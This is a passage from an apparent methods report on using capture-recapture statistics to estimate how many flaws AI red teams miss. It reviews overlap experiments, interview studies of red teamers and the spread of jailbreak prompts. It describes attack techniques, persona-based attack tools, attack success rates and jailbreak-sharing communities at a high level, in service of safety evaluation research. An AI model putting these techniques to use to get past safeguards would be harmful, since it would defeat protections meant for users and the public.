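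The three-sample estimates varied widely. Assuming that the samples were all independent gave a total of 439. The log-linear model with all three pairwise terms gave 880, with a 95% confidence interval from 505 to 1,835. Analysts often choose between such models by scoring how well they fit, with a penalty for extra terms. The model that scored best on two standard measures of this kind left out one of the pairwise terms and gave 688. Sun and colleagues advise against relying on such scores. In their simulations, the 95% intervals from the model that scored best on one of these measures contained the true total at most about 80% of the time.

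A third team is more useful when the developer has also split the flaws by library coverage. The teams are then independent within each group, so no pairwise terms are needed. Outside the library, three pairs of teams give 4.5 expected matches instead of the 1.5 from one pair, which makes the estimate steadier. The formula with pairwise terms would be a bad choice here because there is an 86% chance that no flaw outside the library is found by all three teams. In that case n111 is zero, and the formula gives either an estimate of no remaining flaws or no estimate at all.

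### When nobody knows which flaws are covered

A developer that does not know which tools and techniques the teams used can still assume that the flaws fall into two groups, one easier for the teams to find than the other, even if it cannot tell which flaws are in which group. Statisticians call this a latent class model and try to infer the size of each group and the teams' success rates from the pattern of overlaps.

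Aleshin-Guendel (2020) proved in *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation* that a latent class model needs at least twice as many lists as hidden groups. Each team's findings form one list, so two groups need four teams and three groups need six. With fewer teams, different versions of the model can produce identical data but disagree about how many flaws every team missed, and more findings from the same teams will not settle the question.

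He gives an example with two lists, which here would come from two red teams, A and B, that find 684 flaws between them. The model could have 1,000 flaws, with each team having about a 25% chance of finding each flaw in one half and about a 74% chance for each flaw in the other half. Or it could have 875 flaws, with each team having about a 50% chance of finding each of six in seven of them and almost always finding the rest. Both explanations predict the same counts of flaws found by A only, by B only and by both.

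Researchers have often broken this rule when estimating deaths in armed conflicts and the sizes of other hidden populations. Aleshin-Guendel notes that a popular software package defaults to five groups, which would require ten lists, and that recent studies of this kind generally had fewer than ten. *Multiple systems estimation* is another name for capture–recapture with several lists. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) likewise finds that estimates from this type of model generally do not converge on the true population size.

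Four red teams would satisfy the rule for two hidden groups of flaws. But the developer would also have to assume that there are only two groups, that the flaws within each group are equally easy for any given team to find, and that the teams don't copy one another.

### Reporting a range

If no single estimate is defensible, a developer can report a range. Sun and colleagues set limits on the odds ratio between two lists and calculate every total those limits allow. In the earlier example, where the teams found 60 and 50 flaws and shared 30, limits of 1 and 10 imply that both teams missed between 20 and 200 flaws.

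The lower limit of 1 rules out negative dependence, so it does not suit teams that the developer assigned different subjects. Sun and colleagues also calculate ranges that allow dependence in either direction, for example from one tenth to 10. Here, that would lower the bottom of the range from 20 to 2.

In Brussels they judged that positive dependence was likely, partly because treatment centres had helped to choose the first participants in the field study. Allowing for chance variation as well, their 95% intervals were:

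| Limits on the odds ratios | Estimated number of people who inject drugs |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 429 to 561 |
| 1 to 5 | 434 to 784 |
| 1 to 10 | 436 to 1,310 |

The lower end of the interval barely changes, while the upper end depends almost entirely on the limit the researchers chose. Limiting the three-way interaction instead didn't help. Even when they let the odds ratio between two samples differ by only about 10% depending on whether people were in the third sample, one of their two methods gave an interval from 493 to 2,057 and the other gave no upper bound.

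A range is wrong if the true odds ratio lies outside the assumed limits. In the 200-flaw example, the true ratio is 9.9. A developer who set the upper limit at 5, thinking it generous, would report that 12 to 62 flaws remain, when the actual number is 123.

### Where an upper limit could come from

Sun and colleagues admit that choosing the limits can be difficult, and suggest using a third list to find the smallest odds ratio consistent with the data. For the field study and the crisis centre in Brussels, this minimum is about 1.5. In the three-team example it is 1.09 for each pair, although the true value is 9.9. The method gives a minimum because C may also have missed many of the flaws that A and B both missed.

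Flaws discovered after release also set only a minimum for the odds ratio. Suppose the two teams found 60 and 50 flaws in a model, 30 of them in common, and users later report 30 flaws that were present during testing but that both teams missed. The odds ratio must then be at least (30 × 30) / (30 × 20), or 1.5. Further reports of such flaws can only raise this minimum.

To estimate the odds ratio, a developer needs a set of flaws for which it knows how many both teams missed. It could train known flaws into a copy of the model and have both teams test it, much as the researchers in the railway signalling experiment planted faults in their programs. This seems the most defensible way to set an upper limit, but it would take a lot of flaws. Suppose a developer plants 40 flaws. Both teams find 14, both miss 14, and each finds six that the other misses. The odds ratio is (14 × 14) / (6 × 6),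 or 5.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 21. In the 60, 50 and 30 example, that interval corresponds to between 28 and 421 remaining flaws.

The planted flaws must also resemble the real ones, because the odds ratio depends on the mix of flaws that the library covers and flaws that it doesn't. In the 200-flaw example, the model had 150 flaws outside the library and the odds ratio was 9.9. If it had 1,000 flaws outside the library, two teams with the same library and success rates would have an odds ratio of 3.7. The developer doesn't know the real mix, since the number of uncovered flaws is what it is trying to find out.

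Sun and colleagues advise researchers to publish results for several sets of limits and to say which they prefer and why. In a red-teaming report, this would at least show readers how much of the estimate comes from the findings and how much from the developer's opinion of its teams.

### Newer methods for many lists

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's method combines splitting with additional lists. In the simplest form, an analyst picks two lists and looks only at the members missing from all the others. The analyst assumes that the two lists are independent among those members with the same recorded traits.

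In the three-team example, this means comparing A and B on the flaws that C missed. If the developer has recorded which flaws the library covers, the method correctly estimates that 0.3 covered flaws and 109.3 others remain. Without that record, the estimate is 13.5 × 13.5 / 7.4, or about 25, so adding the third team does little by itself. The correct estimate is also fragile, because it depends on an expected count of only 1.35 uncovered flaws that A and B both found and C missed.

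The method can also use more than two lists at a time, with a log-linear model for the chosen lists. Within each set of traits, it needs some members in every combination of the chosen lists, but not in every combination of all the lists. If the analyst chooses three of five lists, that is seven combinations instead of 31.

Dulce Rubio and Kennedy tested it on records of people killed or disappeared in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. Seven lists named 24,692 victims and recorded their sex, age and location. A log-linear model with the lists merged into three gave an estimate of 30.7 million victims, more than the population of Peru in 1980. They then set a minimum for the estimated probability of each combination of lists. A minimum of 1% gave about 122,000 victims, 4% gave about 70,000 and 10% gave about 52,000. When they instead compared two large lists on the victims missing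 from the five others, a minimum of 1% gave about 67,000, and the estimate quickly settled at around 68,000 as the minimum rose. Analysts can also relax the independence assumption by a chosen amount and report a range, as Sun and colleagues do.

An AI red team would have trouble supplying this kind of data. It may have only dozens of findings, which leaves very few in each combination of lists and traits. Every team would have to describe its flaws by the same traits, such as the type of attack, the language, the subject and whether a public library covers the flaw. The traits also have to explain why two teams would both find a flaw. Age and location do this more plausibly for victims of a conflict than a harm category does for jailbreaks.

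*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) relaxes some of these requirements. It deals with lists on which some members' traits are missing, and applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict. The method could help a developer whose teams recorded the traits in only some of their reports, but not one whose teams never recorded them.

*A continuous-time Markov chain framework for population size estimation from multi-list data* (2026) covers lists that influence one another unequally and lists that record members as they leave the population, such as death records. Ignoring these departures makes the estimate too high. A red team's findings form a list of departures if the developer repairs each flaw as soon as it is reported. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, team A finds 60 of them, and team B, working independently, finds half of the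 flaws that remain. If the developer repairs 30 of A's flaws before B starts, B will find 35 flaws, 15 of them also on A's list, and the ordinary estimate will be 60 × 35 / 15, or 140. To correct for this, the developer would need to know which flaws it had repaired before each team began.

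## Experiments on whether separate teams miss the same things

An experimenter who sees every failure can measure how strongly teams depend on each other, which two lists of findings can't show. Software engineers did this first, with programmers instead of red teams. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students write the same program separately and ran all the versions on the same million tests. A program that fails a test corresponds to a team that misses a flaw.

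### Twenty-seven programs, a million tests

The program was a simplified piece of an anti-missile system. It read radar data, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar echoes fits inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any reference books, reasoning that two companies might also use the same books. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

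Six of the programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the million tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on 127 tests if failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, almost ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed together. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the test statistic was 100.51 and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

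Some pairs of programs were much further from independence than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed 936, including all of those 323. If the two had been independent, they would probably have shared no failures. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so one set of teachers can't explain the overlap.

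Some of the shared mistakes were easy to recognise. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same tests. But a shared mistake did not always lead to many shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, and this made more than one program fail the same test only eight times. Programs also often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. This suggests that looking for similar methods in two red teams' reports is a poor way to judge whether they miss the same flaws.

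### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had helped to propose running several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. He and several of his former students rejected the finding. They argued that Knight and Leveson had run a small class project with too little testing and no proper development process, and that experiments at UCLA with a more rigorous process had given different results.

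*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* appeared almost five years after Knight and Leveson first presented their work. In it, they pointed out that the main UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not published a test of whether failures coincided. The UCLA study's 64-page specification also described algorithms in detail, which left programmers little room to differ, while Knight and Leveson had deliberately left those choices open. Their programs failed 0.07% of tests on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Meanwhile, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in that study.

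The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply, because it answers the complaint about method with data. Knight and Leveson acknowledged two remaining limits, that their result applies to one small problem and that most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. They doubted that professionals would share fewer faults, and noted that their most experienced real-time programmer had written a program with several faults in common with others. Groups of three programs that voted on the answer failed about 0.004% of the time, far less often than single programs, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that separate versions were useless.

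According to the reply, programmers in the main UCLA study removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair was identical. Tests after acceptance revealed five more faults, again including one identical pair. These numbers are small, but they fit with a separate experiment on eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. If AI red teams are similar, the flaws one team misses will disproportionately be ones the next team also misses.

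Butler and Finelli of NASA went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for independence were too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### Programs written by AI models

Researchers have returned to the question now that AI makes it easy to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students, keeping the original specification, the 200-test entry requirement and the million-test trial. Of 69 programs, written by 23 combinations of agent and model in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 tests, compared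 with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Different programming languages did not spread the failures out. Shape of Code redid the calculation for each language:

| Language | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

Only 429 tests in the trial made two or more programs fail, so nearly all of these must be the same tests in all three languages.

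Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity. Neither experiment can settle this, because everyone in both worked from the same specification. Giving some programmers a different specification of the same problem would have shown how much of the overlap came from the wording. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that measures this.

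Voting again reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures per million tests for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of tasks, with 224 short programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of prompting. For each pair of solutions, they calculated how many shared failures to expect under independence by multiplying the numbers of tests the two failed and dividing by the total number of tests. This rearranges the Lincoln–Petersen formula to predict the overlap from a known total.

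Solutions from different models were written differently but failed the same tests far more often than predicted. Letting five programs vote raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement predicted for independent programs. For groups built from a single model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. Some of the shortfall arises because some tests are harder than others, rather than because the models are similar, since the formula treats all tests as equally difficult. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

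This result suggests that two automated red teams may miss the same flaws if the same language model drives both, even when their attack programs and prompts differ.

### Inspectors and known defects

Software inspection is closer to red teaming than programming is, because inspectors look for other people's mistakes. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared estimates from several capture–recapture models with the true number of defects, using records of inspections where that number was known. When there were too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. They recommended a model that allows some defects to be easier to find than others.

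When inspectors discuss a document before handing in their lists, each list contains some of the others' findings, so the lists are not independent. *On the Statistical Analysis of the Number of Errors Remaining in a Software Design Document After Inspection* (Ebrahimi, 1997) proposed an estimate that does not require independent inspectors, though it needs some other assumption instead.

### The same instruction sheet

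There is less evidence about AI red teams, and most of it concerns what makes attacks succeed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work on instructions. It first reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions differed in 13 respects, including length, the harms they named and whether they defined harm at all. Some testers received little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others received a named risk with its own list of subcategories. Feffer and colleagues conclude that two exercises looking for the same kind of harm in the same system might use instructions with almost nothing in common.

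They then took five real sets of instructions, written for human testers at Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy in turn, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific also named a particular poison.

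An attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each set and used an automated method to revise them after each reply. Across five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad category of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower category | 16.1% |
| Specific harm | 17.3% |
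| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. As instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks based on the broad physical-harm instructions succeeded, but only about 5% of those based on the two narrower versions did. Naming a severe harm probably led the attacker to write prompts that the model had learned to refuse.

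Feffer and colleagues assigned the type of harm and the level of detail themselves, so those comparisons are experimental. The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker. Each of the five original texts either had examples or didn't, and the same goes for definitions, so other differences between the texts could explain the results. On their own, the four features in the table account for only about 6% of the variation in the statistical model. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model as both attacker and target.

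Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. The type of harm testers were told to look for therefore mattered nearly as much as which model they attacked. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions never mentioned.

The study did not measure overlap between teams, but its conclusion is relevant to it. Suppose a model has 300 flaws, 100 for each of three types of harm, and each team finds 45% of the flaws of the type on its instruction sheet and 5% of the rest. Each team finds 55 flaws. If both have the same sheet, they share about 21 findings, and the total estimated from that overlap is 146. If their sheets name different harms, they share about five, and the estimate is 637. The model and the teams' skill are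 the same in both cases. These rates are invented, and no experiment has measured real ones for human testers. Feffer and colleagues used only models as attackers and say that simulations are no substitute for research with people.

An earlier study, *STAR* (2024), shows that instructions can also spread human testers across different risks. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated separate instructions for each task from a list of parameters, such as the rule the tester should get the model to break and the demographic group the attack should concern. They reported that this covered the risks better than existing practice at no extra cost.

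### Tools that keep finding the same thing

Developers usually judge an automated attack tool by its success rate, which favors tools that repeat whatever works. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared tools that train a model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones. Among existing methods, the variety of topics fell as the success rate rose.

Two of these tools gave especially narrow results against OpenAI's GPT-4o. One wrote mostly about hackers and the other mostly about assassins. Ding and colleagues measured how much the prompts varied in wording, sentence meaning and topic, using the internal representations of a model trained to recognise harmful content to compare topics. The tool that favoured assassins scored 0.21 for variety of wording, almost the same as the 0.22 for RedTopic, Ding and colleagues' own tool. For variety of topic it scored 0.01, while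 RedTopic scored 0.14. A tool can therefore appear to produce many different attacks while returning to a single subject. Ding and colleagues designed both the topic measure and the tool that does best on it, so independent tests would be useful, but the examples they print also show how narrow the other tools' results were.

Other tools start from a fixed list of harmful goals, so they can't settle on one topic in the same way. But they never go beyond the list, and Ding and colleagues found that they succeeded less often.

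Two teams using the hacker tool would probably have many findings in common, while a team using the hacker tool and a team using the assassin tool might have almost none. Neither result would be evidence about the topics that both tools ignore.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied a different source of narrowness, the character an automated tool writes as. It used RainbowPlus, which rewrites starting prompts to fit various categories of harm and styles of attack, and tested the results on six models. Without a character, RainbowPlus succeeded 15.3% of the time and scored 0.592 for variety of wording. Writing as one fixed expert character, a historical revisionist, raised success to 25.7% and lowered variety slightly, to 0.580. Writing as a political strategist also raised success, and lowered variety further, to 0.553. Variety fell because prompts written for one character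 have elements in common, and two teams that adopted the same character would probably share those elements too.

The trade-off was avoidable. When the program invented a new expert character to suit each prompt, success was 22.3% and variety rose to 0.632. Invented ordinary users gave the most varied wording, 0.670, but hardly raised the success rate. The variety scores measure only differences in wording, and Ding and colleagues' results show that prompts with varied wording can all be about the same topic.

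### What nobody seems to have tested

Deng and colleagues also observed 11 professionals who evaluate and attack AI systems. Participants first spent about ten minutes rewriting three harmful prompts by hand, then ten minutes with a menu of risk categories and attack styles, and finally half an hour with a tool that rewrites prompts to fit characters they had described. Several said the suggestions gave them ideas. One wished the menu had been available at the start, and all were surprised by some of the prompts produced from their own characters.

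Shared material clearly influenced what the participants tried, but the study can't show whether it made them more alike, because everyone used everything in the same order, there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure overlap. It may even have made them less alike. Ten of the 11 described themselves as one of their characters, including their hobbies and often their backgrounds, so the same tool would have given each of them different prompts.

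No published experiment appears to have given a shared prompt library to some human red teamers but not others and compared how much the findings overlapped within each group. In public competitions, many people attack the same model, but they choose their own tools, and those who choose the same one may already think alike. The experiments by Knight and Leveson and by Ron and colleagues show that people working separately can fail on the same cases. But because everyone had the same specification, these experiments can't distinguish the effect of a shared source from that of a hard problem.

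Random assignment would separate the effect of a shared library from the effect of some flaws being easier to find than others. An organiser could recruit, say, 40 testers, give the library to 20 chosen at random, and have all 40 attack the same version of a model for the same length of time without contact with one another. Both groups would face the same easy and hard flaws, so apart from chance, any difference between the groups in the dependence among testers' findings would come from the library. The library would have to be new, because testers in the other group could otherwise find its contents online.

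The organiser should calculate the overlap estimate for pairs of testers within each group and compare those estimates, not raw duplicate rates. Testers with a library will probably find more flaws, and people who find more will share more even if they work independently. For a model with many flaws, each estimate comes close to N / (1 + c), as in the 200-flaw example. N is the same for both groups, so dividing one estimate by the other cancels it. If the estimate is 180 flaws for pairs without the library and 90 for pairs with it, the library has doubled 1 + c. The organiser would not need to plant flaws or know the true total, but would need enough testers for the pairs without the library to share more than a handful of findings.

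## What red teamers say about sharing techniques, data and colleagues

Until someone runs that experiment, much of the evidence on what red teams have in common comes from asking red teamers. In the two months after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events (*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*). Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed people in China who do or manage red teaming at technology companies, universities and government projects (*Organization Matters*, 2025). Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues studied people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, the collections of prompts or conversations that testers use to make models misbehave (*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*,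 2026).

| Study | Interviews | Date | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | 28 | December 2022 to January 2023 | People active in online discussion of jailbreaks, including some professionals |
| Singh and colleagues | 26 | Those quoted are mostly from August to December 2023 | Practitioners and participants in red-teaming events |
| Ren and colleagues | 17, of which 15 in the main study | Published in 2025 | Company red teamers, engineers, a product manager, university researchers and an outside expert |
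| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 | Published in 2026 | 15 PhD students and seven others, in eight countries |

Ren and colleagues report 17 interviews in their abstract but usually count 15 participants in their findings. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 make up the main study.

### Borrowed ideas

Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said they took inspiration from each other's prompts. One had written a blog post about jailbreaks and said most of its examples were other people's, which he had collected and analysed. Another thought the active community was at most about a dozen people on Twitter, who met in group chats, adopted each other's ideas and would "mess around with the same idea over and over". Participants also mentioned Reddit, Discord and TikTok.

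Professional red teamers from different employers had their own invitation-only Slack workspace. Two companies' internal teams could therefore have sources in common without any formal contact between the companies. Inie and colleagues don't say how many people belonged to the workspace or what they discussed.

Inie and colleagues also report that members of professional red teams relied on Twitter to build their own toolkits, but the quotation they give supports a weaker claim. The speaker's team had started with a method from academic research, then gone back to the beginning and started building a set of tools, as Twitter users had been doing. The team could have copied from Twitter or just worked in the same way. Singh and colleagues describe people sharing jailbreaks on social media and the code-publishing site GitHub, but they cite earlier research for this, including the study by Inie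 and colleagues, so their account is not separate confirmation.

Open sharing can also reduce overlap by prompting developers to fix flaws before the next team searches for them. According to Inie and colleagues, many of the techniques they saw no longer work on the most popular models, partly because the community worked in public and developers could see what to fix.

Most participants had no organised way to track their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should have one. They kept notes in scattered documents and apps, or relied on memory. This makes it hard to trace overlapping findings back to a shared source.

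Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques in the interviews. The persuasion and manipulation strategy, for example, includes distracting the model with an unrelated task and gradually moving from a small request to a larger one. The 35 include one technique twice because it appears under two strategies. Anyone counting flaws has to make similar decisions about duplicates.

Inie and colleagues note that most of the categories in other researchers' lists overlap with theirs, and they take this as support for their findings. But the lists, like the findings of different red teams, may overlap because the people behind them share techniques. One comparable list came from 78 prompts on a public jailbreak website, whose contributors may well have borrowed from the people Inie and colleagues interviewed. Another is better evidence because it came from a study of 92 people that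 included novices, but one of the three main approaches in that study was to imitate existing prompts.

### Reused datasets

Ten of the 22 people in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had reused existing datasets, and 12 had created their own. These numbers don't measure how common reuse is, because the researchers deliberately invited similar numbers of each. The groups also overlapped, since two of the three participants who described taking material from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, or BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, counted as creators.

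Some red teamers reused a dataset because few others existed at the time. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. This is a good reason, since attack methods tested on different requests are hard to compare. But if two teams use AdvBench and find that a model gives the same kinds of forbidden advice, part of their agreement comes from the requests in AdvBench.

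People who reused a dataset usually kept its categories of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely questioned these definitions. One considered their dataset representative because it covered every category in a published list of risks, but the list itself may have been incomplete. One exception was a participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another well-known collection, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them.

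Reused datasets can also be repetitive. BeaverTails has more than 100 labelled harmful actions, but one participant said many were the same action in different words. Another found that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Two teams could therefore draw different prompts from one dataset and still find the same flaws, and comparing their reports for identical prompts would not reveal the shared source.

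While looking for people to interview, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched for red-teaming datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and data. They stopped after the top 100 results because many of the later ones duplicated higher-ranked datasets, which is some evidence of copying that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Singh and colleagues report that a public event, the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, also produced an open dataset of conversations that had elicited harmful content, and that a bug bounty programme drew on it the following year.

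Participants had habits in common as well as data. Of the 22, 19 studied only single prompts and replies, although Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation. Two teams that test only single prompts will both miss flaws that appear later in a conversation, even if they use completely different datasets. All 22 participants had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming.

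Several participants also used published classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, to select prompts or judge replies. If a classifier fails to recognise a harmful reply, every team that relies on that classifier would miss it. Eight participants included some human checking, which would catch some of these cases.

### Instructions and colleagues

Ren and colleagues found that some red teams in China took their targets from lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce the terms. At a social media company, four colleagues each checked a different set of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the list.

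Ren and colleagues don't say whether any two organisations worked from the same list. Doing so would increase the overlap between the organisations' findings. When a team divides a list among its members, their findings overlap less.

The expert with the list of sensitive terms also said that a manager had told the testers to use their imagination, saying engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. Two teams given both instructions would aim at the same targets but avoid well-known ways to reach them. Ren and colleagues point out that the documented strategies might still have been relevant. If so, both teams would miss flaws that an ordinary user could find by copying a public jailbreak.

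Methods also spread between colleagues. One red teamer at an outsourcing firm needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a model. He collected some from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each item several ways. His whole team adopted the method.

Familiarity with the model can narrow the search too. A participant in Ren and colleagues' study said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs from that angle and become less creative. Singh and colleagues similarly found that red teamers need to know how models work to have any idea where to look, but that this knowledge can make them complacent and lead them to focus on known kinds of failure.

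One interviewee with a security background complained that much of what people called red teaming for generative AI was "scanning for normal things" that developers should have checked before release. Several teams doing this would mostly report the same obvious flaws.

### Automated tools

Ren and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against shared tools as an explanation for overlap. Of their 15 main participants, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. Shared tools could therefore have explained little of the overlap among red teamers like these at the time.

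This evidence has limits. The complaint that automated tools could not judge some content accurately applies to programs that score replies, and not necessarily to programs that write attacks. Some participants also used AI selectively, as the red teamer with the misinformation did, and a university researcher in the study described using optimisation algorithms to generate attack prompts. The 15 participants were all in one country, and more than half had less than a year's experience, so they may not be typical of red teamers elsewhere.

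The dataset builders depended more on automation. Most saw red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, and using language models to judge the results had become standard. One had run a competition with more than two million chats, far too many for people to check. Participants still worried about these judges, which could give the same prompt a different score when they assessed it again. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most trusted human judgement more, but it was impractical at this scale.

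Both studies may already be out of date on this point. One dataset builder described the field as about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's release, which suggests that at least some of those interviews took place around 2024. In the 2026 paper by Deng and colleagues, professionals tried a tool in a research session rather than choosing one for their own work. Tools have improved, but these studies do not show how many working red teamers now rely on them.

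If red teamers come to trust automated tools, the overlap between teams may rise. A participant in Ren and colleagues' study wanted experts from many fields to contribute starting datasets and principles for training better tools. A tool built this way might find more flaws than any existing one, but every team that adopted it would start from the same examples.

### Who gets interviewed

Interviews are good evidence that channels for sharing exist and of how people use them, but they can't show how much overlap the channels cause. None of the four studies compared two teams' findings on the same model. A red teamer who learned a technique in a group chat can't know whether he would have thought of it anyway, and not everyone will remember where an idea came from.

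The way researchers find interviewees can also make red teamers look more connected than they are. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each of them to suggest others. Suppose 100 of the people who attack language models trade ideas in group chats and the other 900 work alone. Researchers who start with the most active posters and follow their recommendations could interview 28 people, all from the 100, and conclude that everyone shares ideas, when 90% do not.

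The researchers' definition of red teaming adds to the problem because it includes sharing the results with peers, which excludes anyone who kept every jailbreak private. They were also close to the community they studied, and one interviewee joined them to help analyse the interviews. This probably helped them understand what people meant, but it makes the finding that red teaming is a team effort harder to apply outside that community.

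Ren and colleagues also asked participants to recruit others from their networks. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ranked possible participants by how often people had downloaded, starred or cited their work, and invited the highest-ranked first. This favours people whose datasets or papers are popular. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study is weak evidence about developers' internal teams.

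Inie and colleagues and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues both stopped recruiting at saturation, the point at which they judged that further interviews would add little. This is standard practice, but it resembles inferring that few flaws remain when red teams keep reporting the same ones. When interviewees have recommended one another, their answers may be similar partly because they had already exchanged ideas, and people outside their network might have described other ways of working.

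## How jailbreak prompts spread through forums and prompt collections

Forum posts have dates and account names, so researchers can trace a shared jailbreak without relying on anyone's memory of where it came from. The most detailed record is in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts that people shared during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from three sections of the forum site Reddit, six invitation-only groups on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-collection websites and two existing datasets.

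Jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 (79%) of them posted just one. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, posting nine each on average. The most active account posted 36 across three Discord groups in 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The data leave out people who copy prompts but never post, so a few persistent posters could have supplied many more users than the data show.

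### Following a prompt from one platform to the next

Shen and colleagues looked for copies by measuring how many single-character changes would turn one jailbreak into another. They linked pairs that were similar enough and used a standard algorithm to sort the network into 131 "communities" of related prompts. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (word fragments) long. Two people working separately are unlikely to write such long and similar texts, so finding two prompts in the same community is good evidence of copying. But the method misses anyone who borrows a trick and rewords it, so it understates how far ideas spread.

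About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and soon drop the others. If so, two red teams searching different places would mostly come across the same few large families.

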